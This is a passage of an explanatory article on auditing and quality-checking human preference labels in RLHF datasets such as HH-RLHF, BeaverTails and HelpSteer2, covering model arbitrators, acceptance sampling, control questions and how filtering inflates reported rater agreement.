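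In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google published a more elaborate audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a *model arbitrator*, a language model that decides whether a human label is wrong. They were mainly interested in suspicious labels, but also had Gemini check 1,837 random training records as a control. It marked the labels on 15.8% of them as wrong.

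| Study | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher preferred the other response | 37% of about 320 comparisons |
| Xu and colleagues | A reward model trained on the labels scored the rejected response higher | 25% of training comparisons |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 chose the rejected response at least three times out of four | 27% of 76,256 comparisons |
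| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flagged a label, probably on a single response | 39% of 321,600 samples |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini called the label objectively wrong when shown a conflicting record | 16% of 1,837 random comparisons |

These five figures measure different things. In one comparison, both responses refuse to help steal a car, but only one suggests a taxi app. If the rater chose the refusal without the app, a researcher would count the label as a mismatch only if they preferred the other refusal. A reward model would flag the label if most raters had favoured practical suggestions in other comparisons. GPT-4 had to choose one of the responses unless it found both toxic or harmful. Gemini had instructions to leave such close comparisons alone.

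The 25% of labels that Xu and colleagues flipped does not confirm the 25% error rate derived from 63% agreement, because the labels that conflicted with the reward model may not be the ones the researchers disagreed with.

### How the Google audit finds suspicious labels

Checking every training comparison with Gemini would take 160,800 calls, so Song and colleagues used a smaller model to find the most suspicious ones. They assumed that similar conversations usually lead to similar choices.

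For each record, software finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. The researchers then give the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both responses in random order, and note the probability it assigns to the rater's choice. They repeat this 15 times, each time adding one of the similar records and its label as an example.

If the probability of the rater's choice falls from 50% without an example to 20% with one, the change in log probability is ln(0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92, which suggests that the two labels conflict. The researchers average the 15 changes and measure how many standard deviations this average lies from the averages of the record's neighbours. They flag the most extreme records at both ends.

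At the low end, the label looked ordinary on its own but became improbable once the model was shown how raters had handled similar cases. Methods that scored each record separately missed more than 99% of the errors the audit confirmed at this end. At the high end, the label was already so improbable that showing the model an example usually raised the label's probability.

This flagged 8,500 training records, or 5.3%, after less than ten hours of processing on a single graphics chip. (In a smaller audit of another dataset, about 1% of records went to the arbitrator.) The researchers then gave Gemini each flagged record and, for comparison, the neighbour that had lowered its probability the most. They asked Gemini to decide whether at least one of the two labels was objectively wrong.

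In the training data, Gemini classified 32.4% of flagged records as mislabelled, compared with 14.9% of a random control group. It identified 3,873 bad labels, including those on neighbouring records. If the 15.8% rate from the larger set of random records holds throughout the training data, Gemini would reject about 25,000 labels, of which the audit found only about 15%. Flagging is therefore a good way to choose which labels to check first, but most of the labels Gemini would reject are unflagged.

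The result was similar in the test split of 8,552 comparisons. Gemini judged the flagged record mislabelled in 31.5% of cases and the random one in 18.4%. It found 191 wrong labels among the flagged records and their neighbours.

The label on one of the 191 is hard to defend. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The response labeled as better suggests trying to drive first as a test, and the other advises against driving drunk and suggests a bus or an Uber.

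The audit paired this record with a request for help escaping a drink-driving charge by cheating, where the label favoured a refusal. Both conversations concern drink-driving, but a rater could hold almost any combination of views on them without contradicting themselves. Gemini's verdict is therefore based almost entirely on its assessment of the first label, rather than on a contradiction between the two.

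Gemini's instructions also gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of the guidelines to follow, but Anthropic had asked raters in the helpfulness task simply to choose the more helpful and honest response. A rater could follow Anthropic's instructions and still produce a label that Gemini would mark as wrong.

### How far three arbitrators agree

Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two other models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to test whether the results depended on Gemini. Among the 448 pairs with verdicts from all three models, Gemini classified 38.4% as mislabeled, Llama 35.0% and Claude 25.2%. Verdicts from any two models matched on 60–68% of pairs, and all three matched on 48%.

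Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the three had flagged pairs at these rates but independently, they would all have agreed on a third of them:

0.384 × 0.350 × 0.252 + 0.616 × 0.650 × 0.748 = 0.33

With two possible verdicts, 48% unanimity means that a pair of arbitrators agreed about 65% of the time on average. Chance would produce about 56%, so the average kappa is roughly 0.22, slightly below the 0.26 for Anthropic's raters and researchers. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the audit's arbitrators judged labels selected as doubtful and answered a different question about them. Even so, a developer who replaces human reviewers with one of these models can't assume that another model would return the same verdicts.

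Song and colleagues think the arbitrators differ mainly in how strict they are before they call a label wrong. Strictness alone can't explain a figure as low as 48%. If the models ranked the pairs in the same order and only drew the line in different places, Llama would flag every pair that Claude flagged, and Gemini would flag every pair that Llama flagged. They would then disagree only on the 13% of pairs that Gemini flagged and Claude did not, and would be unanimous on the other 87%.

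Random variation doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Gemini judged 99 of the training pairs a second time, it gave the same verdict on 90. The models' standards for what makes a label wrong appear to be fairly stable but different, so the list of errors depends heavily on which model arbitrates. All three confirmed only 38 of the 191 errors on Gemini's list.

### Whether the raters were wrong

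A rater's label may differ from a model's because the rater had an unusual but genuine preference or followed different instructions, so the difference alone doesn't show that the rater made a mistake.

Song and colleagues respond partly by pointing to their controls. Gemini rejected random labels much less often than flagged ones, so it wasn't rejecting everything. They also had three other models choose the better response. These models' choices differed from the human label about 37% of the time on the full test split, 73–83% of the time on the errors that Gemini had confirmed, and 87–95% of the time on those that all three arbitrators had confirmed.

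This evidence is weaker than it looks. On flagged records that Gemini had cleared, the same three models still disagreed with the human label 53–61% of the time. Much of the increase from 37% was therefore present before Gemini confirmed anything, which is unsurprising when a language model's predictions determine which records to flag. Models trained on similar data may also share biases. The researchers acknowledge this risk but did not collect new human labels, which could have settled the matter.

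As further evidence, they trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked whether it learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. Late in training, the model ranked 71% of clean training comparisons correctly but matched the recorded choice on only 41% of the confirmed errors. It had learned the opposite of many of these labels despite training on them.

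The test shows that the confirmed errors go against the pattern in the rest of the data, but genuine minority preferences would too. If four in five raters like short answers, a model trained on the data will learn to score short answers higher, and the other raters' labels will look like mistakes. This is a particular concern for HH-RLHF because its designers told raters to use their own judgement.

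A rater may also have had no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Repeated answers from the same person could help separate a firm minority view from a passing one, but HH-RLHF has only one label for each comparison, so later auditors can't make that distinction.

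It is easier to show that a label is wrong when someone can check the facts. Song and colleagues also examined HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Among the 8,433 responses rated 4, they looked for those that, when used as examples, made other top-rated responses less probable. They then paired these with similar responses rated 0 or 1. Gemini found a contradiction in 18 of the resulting 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 control pairs.

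In one of the 18, a student asked for studies on systems for reporting road problems. One response listed citations that the auditors could not verify and received a 4, while a similar response full of unverifiable statistics received a 1. If the cited sources don't exist, the 4 is wrong regardless of the rater's taste.

The rate among flagged pairs was 4.5 times the rate among controls, but with so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13. The score that worked on HelpSteer2 did no better than random selection on HH-RLHF, so the researchers needed a different one there. Someone auditing a third dataset couldn't know in advance which score to use.

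### What repairing the labels achieved

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the HH-RLHF training data. For the repaired version, they flipped 2,890 labels and deleted 974 comparisons in which Gemini had judged both labels in a pair wrong. They measured *reward accuracy*, the share of test comparisons on which the trained model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

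| Training data | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Nearly all flagged records deleted, without arbitration | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 68.96% | 69.77% |

Repairing the data improved accuracy by 0.5–0.6 points, or about 50 of some 8,500 test comparisons. A large gain was unlikely because the repair changed only 2.4% of the training data. Another run on the repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, beat the original data by only 0.1–0.3 points. The researchers also continued training from a shared checkpoint about four-fifths of the way through, with five runs on each version of the data. The repaired data gave an average gain of 0.15 points, but this experiment could measure only the effect of repaired labels late in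 training. The repaired data did better in each experiment, at least on average, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

The gain was larger on the 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed. It was 3.6 points in the five-run experiment, and every run on repaired data beat every run on the original data. This is partly because a model trained on Gemini's corrections learns Gemini's standard. But on the full repaired test, 48 of the 50 additional correct answers came from comparisons that kept their original human labels, so the benefit was not limited to labels Gemini had changed.

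Deleting nearly all the flagged records, including thousands that Gemini would have cleared, gave 45 more correct answers on the repaired test. Using Gemini's 8,500 verdicts on the training data added another five, so most of the improvement did not require an arbitrator.

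## BeaverTails: accepting or rejecting batches on an inspected sample

A team at Peking University inspected part of every batch of labels it received from a labelling company and rejected batches that did not meet its standard. A year earlier, Anthropic had left most of its raters' labels unchecked. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting Peking University dataset, which contains 333,963 safety labels on about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

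A rater reads a question, such as how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and a model's answer. The rater checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and labels it safe only if none applies. In a second stage, the rater ranks several answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

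### How the inspection worked

The labelling company, AIJet Data, chose 70 full-time raters from about 200 candidates. All 70 had matched Ji and colleagues' answers on at least 90% of a test. When a rater finished a batch, AIJet's own reviewers checked every item in it. The researchers then checked a sample of at least 10%, and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before the team could reject it. The researchers did not require 100% agreement because they considered it unrealistic, commercially unworkable for AIJet and likely to add more of their own biases to the data.

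In the first two weeks the researchers rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Since every rater had already scored 90% on the entry test, the test questions were probably clearer than the real ones.

At first, raters judged whether an answer was harmless and then ranked it, all in one stage. The raters and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful, and about how a model should handle topics such as gun control. The rankings made sense only if the safety labels were right, so many rankings were unusable. The team then replaced the broad question with the 14 narrower ones and moved the ranking to a separate stage. The InstructGPT team had similarly replaced its question about potential harm.

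Ji and colleagues say that this change increased agreement by about 15%. In total, agreement rose by about 25 percentage points, measured from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second. Even if the 15% means percentage points, about ten points must have come from something else, such as practice or the almost daily discussion of raters' questions.

### Better labels or raters who know the inspectors' views

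Agreement with an inspector can rise because raters make fewer mistakes or because they learn what the inspector wants. The two are hard to separate in BeaverTails because the researchers who inspected the labels also wrote the definition of harm. They instructed raters that a flat refusal is safe, but that an answer with advice, facts or legal grounds is safer. A rater who used to rank the flat refusal first and now ranks it second will agree with the researchers more often, but the earlier ranking was a mistake only under the researchers' definition.

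That change would suit a developer who wants raters to apply one written policy. It is less useful if the labels are supposed to show what people in general find harmful, because the data no longer reflect the raters' own views. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, which may narrow the range of preferences further. Labels that passed inspection in 2023 can also be wrong under a different policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) changed some labels in BeaverTails and other safety datasets to fit a single policy, and attributed some of the changes to borderline items.

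Raters agreed with each other on 81.68% of safety labels, which gives some idea of how far the inspection results extend to the full dataset. If two raters each match the researchers 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they would agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. The safety labels therefore look about as consistent as the later inspections suggest.

Raters agreed with each other on only 62.39% of BeaverTails' helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of its harmlessness comparisons, which is too low to fit the 90% rule. If two raters each match a fixed set of answers on 90% of two-way comparisons, they can differ from each other on at most 20%, even if they never depart from those answers on the same item. These raters differed on nearly 40%. Perhaps the 88–92% mainly concerned safety labels, or the researchers accepted any ranking they found defensible. The released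 comparisons may also include many that were less consistent than the ones inspected at the end. A buyer shouldn't assume that the 90% rule guarantees 90% agreement on preferences.

A team could test whether its raters had really improved by mixing early and late labels and giving them to reviewers who had no part in the training. If those reviewers also preferred the late labels, the raters would have learned more than the inspectors' habits.

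### The industrial origin of the method

*Acceptance sampling* means accepting or rejecting a whole batch after inspecting a sample of it. Engineers at Bell, the American telephone company, developed the theory for inspecting manufactured parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability to limit the risk of accepting poor material while keeping the cost of inspection low. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the practice then spread during the Second World War because the armed forces had to check large amounts of equipment.

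A sampling plan has two numbers: the sample size, n, and the largest number of defects the inspector will tolerate, c. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of accepting it is the chance of finding c defects or fewer:

P(accept) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.

The buyer chooses a defect rate low enough to accept and another high enough to reject. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. Rates between the two form an *indifference zone*, where the buyer can tolerate either decision.

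In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), Dodge and Romig work through an example with a batch of 1,000 parts. The buyer is willing to take a one-in-ten chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects. The factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%, and an inspector checks every part in any batch that fails.

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that a typical batch fails | Average number of parts inspected |
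|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

All four plans give the buyer the same protection against a batch with 3% defective parts. The plan with the smallest sample is the most expensive overall because a single defect triggers a full inspection, and more than a quarter of ordinary batches have at least one defect in the sample. In the cheapest plan, 170 parts are inspected and the batch is accepted if no more than two are defective.

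Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether to accept a batch without measuring its error rate precisely. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) show in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that checking 100 items from a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5% gives a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. They found that data-labelling teams usually choose sample sizes without any statistical justification, and proposed acceptance sampling because it requires fewer checks than estimating the error rate.

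### What a 90% rule lets through

The BeaverTails paper gives no batch size, and the effect of its rule depends on that number. Suppose the researchers would disagree with 15% of a batch's labels. If they inspect 20 labels and tolerate two disagreements, the batch passes about 40% of the time. If they inspect 100 and tolerate ten, it passes about 10% of the time.

| Labels in the batch the researchers would dispute | 20 inspected | 100 inspected | 500 inspected |
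|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% pass | 99% pass | over 99.9% pass |
| 10% | 68% pass | 58% pass | 54% pass |
| 15% | 40% pass | 10% pass | under 0.1% pass |

These figures assume that the batch is much larger than the sample. If the sample is a tenth of the batch, the 40% and 10% each fall by about one percentage point.

The rejections in the first two weeks were almost certainly justified. A batch with 35% disagreement would pass an inspection of 20 items only about 1% of the time. By the end of the two months, though, agreement was close to the threshold, where the result depends heavily on which items are sampled. With 100 items inspected, a batch at 92% agreement passes about 82% of the time and one at 88% passes about 33% of the time. A vendor could have one batch accepted and the next rejected even if the quality of its work had not changed.

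The two-person requirement may also have made rejection less likely. If two researchers each had to find too many disagreements in separate samples of 100, a batch with 15% disagreement would pass about 19% of the time, compared with 10% if one researcher could reject it. Resubmission also makes acceptance more likely. If a vendor returned the same batch unchanged and 20 fresh items were inspected each time, a batch with 15% disagreement would be accepted within three attempts about 79% of the time.

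Many of the accepted batches can be bad even when the consumer's risk is low. If every batch from a vendor had 15% disagreement, a 100-item inspection would pass one batch in ten, and all the accepted batches would be bad.

The buyer could aim to accept batches with 5% disagreement at least 95% of the time and batches with 15% disagreement no more than 10% of the time. To meet both targets with the smallest single sample, the buyer would check 77 items and accept the batch if there were seven or fewer disagreements. This plan would accept about 96% of batches with 5% disagreement and about 9% of those with 15%.

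### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Those 77 items are 39% of a batch of 200 but 1.5% of a batch of 5,000. Inspecting 10% of each batch would mean checking 20 items in the small one, which is too few, and 500 in the large one, which is far more than needed to decide whether to accept it.

If 5% of a large batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct labels in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 with no errors therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that less than 5% of the batch is wrong. To support the claim that less than 1% is wrong, the inspector needs a sample of 299 with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of items inspected gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate when the sample has no errors.

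| Batch size | A 10% sample | Clean sample needed for "under 5% wrong" | Clean sample needed for "under 1% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 51 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 57 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 59 | 294 |
| Very large | 10% of the batch | 59 | 299 |

Batch size makes little difference except in small batches, where the sample is a large share of the batch. Klie and colleagues found that increasing the batch beyond 1,000 items changed the required sample size only slightly, and they note that a team can often inspect smaller batches in full.

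If 1% of the labels in a batch are wrong, 59 checks will find at least one error about 45% of the time, so requiring a sample with no errors means rejecting many good batches. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample reduces that risk.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent, but the InstructGPT team found that comparisons from one ranking are related. A sample of 99 comparisons from 33 rankings of three answers is therefore less informative than 99 comparisons from separate rankings. Klie and colleagues recommend sampling at the level where errors are independent. For BeaverTails, this would mean sampling whole prompts, ideally from many raters.

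### When the reviewer is wrong

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. That may be reasonable for some machine parts, but not for judging whether an answer is harmful. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard for this kind of inspection, now includes a clause on inspection errors.

Suppose a reviewer labels safe and unsafe answers correctly 95% of the time, and a share q of the batch's labels is right. If the reviewer and the raters err independently, the earlier agreement formula becomes:

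agreement = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.90q

Setting this to 0.90 gives q = 0.85 / 0.90, so about 94.4% of the batch's labels must be correct for an expected agreement of 90%. Expected agreement would be only 86% if 90% of the labels were correct, and only 95% if all of them were.

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the raters must be perfect to reach 90% agreement on average. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time, no batch can be expected to reach 90%, although some will pass by chance. A buyer should therefore first measure how often two of its own reviewers agree before setting a threshold. Researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a 90% rule would have rejected most of their work.

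A reviewer who tends to overlook errors has the opposite effect. If 15% of the labels are wrong and the reviewer notices four-fifths of the errors, the batch appears to have 12% wrong. Its chance of passing an inspection of 100 items rises from about 10% to 33%. Reviewers who can see the original label may be especially likely to miss errors, because accepting a label takes less effort than making a fresh judgement. They can avoid this by labelling the item before seeing the rater's answer.

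Overwriting labels can also make a batch worse. A reviewer who replaces every label they disagree with is in effect relabelling the batch, so its final error rate will be the reviewer's own. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, a batch with 15% wrong labels improves to 5%, but one with 3% wrong worsens to 5%. Sending the disputed items to another person would avoid some of the added errors.

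### Cost, harm and a rater's record

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the label, the rater and the reviewer. If the reviewer's judgement replaces the rater's, the average gain from a check is:

(rater's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a wrong label

Suppose checking a label costs $1, a wrong label costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. If a rater is wrong 15% of the time, each check saves an average of $2 before its own cost, so all of that rater's labels are worth checking. If a rater is wrong 8% of the time, each check saves only 60 cents, which is less than it costs. But if a wrong label costs $100, checking the second rater saves $3 per label. Even when checking every label isn't worthwhile, a small random sample is, because the developer needs it to estimate the error rates.

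Some mistakes in a batch also do more harm than others. In a dataset that trains a safety filter, labelling a dangerous answer as safe may do much more damage than the reverse. Serious categories can also be rare, and Ji and colleagues say that child abuse and animal abuse were underrepresented in their data. If 1% of a batch concerns a particular harm, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time. Dodge and Romig intended sampling for characteristics where a few defects would do no serious harm, and suggested that vital characteristics might call for full inspection. By the same reasoning, a team could check every item in the most serious categories and a small share of the rest.

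*Stratified sampling* divides the batch into groups and draws a random sample from each. Dodge and Romig recommended it when quality is likely to vary within a batch. Suppose ten raters each supply 100 labels. Nine of the raters get 5% of their labels wrong, and the tenth gets half wrong, so the overall error rate is 9.5%. If a perfect reviewer checks 100 labels drawn at random from the whole batch, and at least 90 must be correct, the batch passes about 65% of the time. The tenth rater's 50 wrong labels are then accepted with the rest.

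If the reviewer takes ten items from each rater instead, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least three errors in the bad rater's sample, and only about a 1% chance for each of the other raters. The team can then check all the work of any rater with three or more errors. When the team samples some groups at a higher rate than others, it must weight each group's results by that group's share of the batch to estimate the overall error rate.

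The ISO standard is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. If there are several producers, inspectors must apply it to each separately. A labelling project would therefore need a separate record for each rater, or at least for each vendor.

The buyer sets an *acceptance quality limit*, which ISO defines as the highest average percentage of defective items that is acceptable. Inspection begins at a normal level, tightens if quality falls, and stops if quality stays poor. A producer with consistently good results moves to smaller samples. The 2026 edition added a procedure under which inspectors skip some of that producer's batches, chosen at random so the producer can't predict which ones will go unchecked.

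*VQA Therapy* (2023) used a simple version of this with crowd workers who outlined the part of an image that supports an answer. The researchers reviewed ten random tasks from each of 20 workers and gave feedback. Twelve workers had no problems in the first review, 18 had none in the second and all 20 passed the third. The researchers kept monitoring the eight who had made mistakes at the start. They also inspected at least ten recent tasks from any worker who chose certain unusual answers more than 1.25 times as often as average.

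Ten tasks are too few to rank workers reliably. If all 20 workers had made mistakes on 5% of tasks, on average about 12 would have completed ten tasks without one, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. The eight who received extra monitoring may therefore have been no worse than the others. Singling them out by chance does little harm if it only leads to another check, but cutting someone's pay on the same evidence would be unfair.

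### Stopping an inspection early

An inspector who finds 20 correct labels in a row may not need to check all 77 items. Under Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the inspector reassesses the evidence after each item and stops as soon as it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

With the same 5% and 15% rates as before, a disagreement is three times as likely in the bad batch as in the good one (0.15 / 0.05 = 3), and an agreement is 0.895 times as likely (0.85 / 0.95). The inspector starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 3 after each disagreement and by 0.895 after each agreement.

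For a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the stopping points are approximately:

reject when the score reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

accept when it falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.105

Three disagreements at the start give a score of 27, and the inspector rejects the batch. Twenty-one agreements in a row bring the score down to 0.097, and the inspector accepts the batch. Each disagreement offsets about ten agreements.

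On average, the inspector needs about 40 checks for a batch with 5% disagreement and about 35 for one with 15%. Near 9%, where the results don't clearly support accepting or rejecting the batch, the average is about 55, and some inspections can take many more. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the single-sample plan and using that plan's limit to decide. In their calculations, sequential inspection capped this way needed about half as many checks as estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

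Klie and colleagues also simulated their acceptance plans on two datasets with known errors. The plans rejected almost every sample from CoNLL 2003, a news dataset with mistakes in 6.4% of its sentences. With an acceptable error rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, the plans accepted some samples and rejected others from IMDB, a set of film reviews with 2% wrong labels. This was expected because 2% lies in the indifference zone between the two rates. Klie and colleagues had not yet tried the plans in a live project, where checks may arrive in groups and errors may cluster by rater.

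When a sequential inspection stops early, the share of errors in the sample is a biased estimate of the batch's error rate, because a chance run of errors can end the inspection before later correct labels balance it. A team that also wants to publish an error rate should draw a separate sample of fixed size.

### How many hidden test questions

Batch inspection happens after the work is done, whereas hidden questions with reference labels, called *control questions*, test raters as they work. Using more control questions measures the rater better but leaves fewer answers on the items the team wants labelled.

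Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker has a constant bias, such as always guessing too low, plus random error. The team estimates that bias from the control questions, subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the results. If each worker answers ℓ questions, of which k are controls, the average squared error is proportional to:

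(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

The first part shrinks as the team learns more about each worker's bias, and the second part grows as fewer answers remain for the real items. The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. For 100 questions, the exact best value is nine. Using 20 instead increases the squared error by about 7%, and using one or 50 increases it by about two-thirds.

If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number of control questions rises to about √(3ℓ), or 17 out of 100. A *joint* method, which scores workers on their agreement with each other as well as on the controls, needs fewer, about 100 / √400 = 5 under the simple model with 400 real items. But when the researchers deliberately used a wrong model of the workers' errors, the joint method needed nearly half of all questions as controls and did worse than the simpler method.

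They tested the rules on 155 students who guessed the prices of household goods and 386 people who predicted margins in American football games. The predicted number of controls matched the football results well. The predicted number was somewhat too low for the prices, but this made little difference to accuracy. The students all tended to guess too low, an error they could not have discovered by comparing answers.

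For 1,000 questions, the square-root rule gives about 32 controls, or 3%. OpenAI put 10–20% of questions in its shared pool, but it used the pool to judge and train raters. The rule is for finding the best way to combine numerical answers, so it doesn't apply directly to choices between two responses, and it is even less suitable for deciding which raters to dismiss. If raters must get at least eight of ten control questions right, one with a true accuracy of 70% will pass about 38% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% will fail about 7% of the time.

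Control questions also become less reliable when they are reused. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers can recognise and flag questions that come up repeatedly from a small pool. Their scores on those questions then no longer show how carefully they do the rest of their work. Reference labels can also be wrong, which penalises raters who answer correctly. If many otherwise reliable raters disagree with a reference label, the person who wrote it should check it before it counts against anyone.

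## HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3: extra raters for disputed items, and outliers dropped

The Peking University team accepted or rejected whole batches of labels, but the chip maker NVIDIA settled disputes one response at a time when it built HelpSteer2, a dataset of 21,362 rated responses (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 raters in the United States read pairs of responses to the same prompt and scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset had only one rater per response. Early trials convinced the team that agreement between raters was crucial for training, so it asked for at least three per response in HelpSteer2.

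### Three raters, then five

If the three helpfulness scores for a response were more than 2 points apart, two more raters scored it. The team then kept the three labels that agreed most. The vendor, Scale AI, put every label through automated checks and at least two human reviews. It removed the labels of raters whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped a prompt if the scores for either of its responses were still more than 2 points apart.

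Responses had 3.41 raters on average. If each started with three raters and escalated ones got two more, the team escalated about one response in five (0.41 / 2 ≈ 0.2).

Suppose a response gets scores of 0, 0 and 3. If the extra raters give it 3 and 4, the closest three scores are 3, 3 and 4, and the response counts as helpful. If they give it 0 and 1, the closest three are all 0, and the response counts as useless. In both cases, the three remaining scores show almost no disagreement.

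Quadratic-weighted kappa rose at each stage:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the last filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The last filter removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all labels. The outlier rule and the last filter account for the loss of only about 21% of labels, since keeping three labels on each of 90 responses leaves 270 of the 341 labels on 100 responses. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from failed reviews and removed raters.

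### Agreement from random scores

If five raters choose between A and B at random, at least three of them will always pick the same answer. Keeping only the three closest labels therefore gives perfect agreement even when the labels are random.

NVIDIA's rule is less extreme, because the scale has five points and only disputed responses get extra raters. But even random scores would appear to agree fairly well under it. If three raters each pick a score from 0 to 4 at random, their scores fall within 2 points of each other 52% of the time. Dropping the other 48% would give the remaining responses a weighted kappa of 0.50. Adding two random scores to each disputed response and keeping the three scores closest together would give the full set a weighted kappa of about 0.67.

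The last filter would not remove any of these random responses, because any five scores between 0 and 4 include three within 2 points of each other. The middle score is always within 2 points of the lowest or the highest. So either the 10% of samples that NVIDIA dropped had fewer than five usable scores, or the team looked at more than the closest three helpfulness scores for each response.

The real scores were far from random. Only about a fifth of responses needed extra raters, compared with 48% under random scoring. Extra raters can also improve a label. If raters make independent errors and are each right 83% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the majority of five is right 96% of the time. But agreement among the three labels kept can't show whether the extra raters improved the label.

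### How much clearer guidelines contributed

During the project, NVIDIA clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 through a combination of these clarifications and the removal of poor raters and outlying labels. The further rise to 0.791 was entirely due to selection, since no label changed.

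The verbosity scores suggest that some of the earlier improvement was real. The last filter was based only on helpfulness. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Keeping the closest three labels probably had a similarly narrow effect, if the team chose them by helpfulness. But kappa for verbosity had already risen from 0.342 to 0.536, so most of that rise probably came from clearer guidelines or from removing careless raters.

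For helpfulness, there is no way to separate the two from the published figures, but a second release from the same project shows how much selection can do by itself. After scoring the two responses, raters also compared them on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured agreement on these comparisons before and after filtering:

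| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All valid labels | 0.489 |
| Closest three, without the 10% of items where they spread over more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| Also without items whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

For example, if raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the team drops the item. If the labels are −2, 1, 1 and 2, the team keeps the last three and removes the only rating that favoured the first response. The team also left items out of training if their labels averaged close to zero, as −1, −1 and 1 do. These made up 22% of the items that had survived the earlier filter.

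Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 because the team filtered labels it already had, not because of its guidelines. The final figure describes the filtered dataset, and Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of good reliability. The earlier figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how often two of these raters would agree on a new item.

Dropping outliers also leaves in place any bias that most raters share. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. This may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses, or because raters favoured whichever response they read last, a bias that dropping outliers would tend to preserve.

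### The case for the rule

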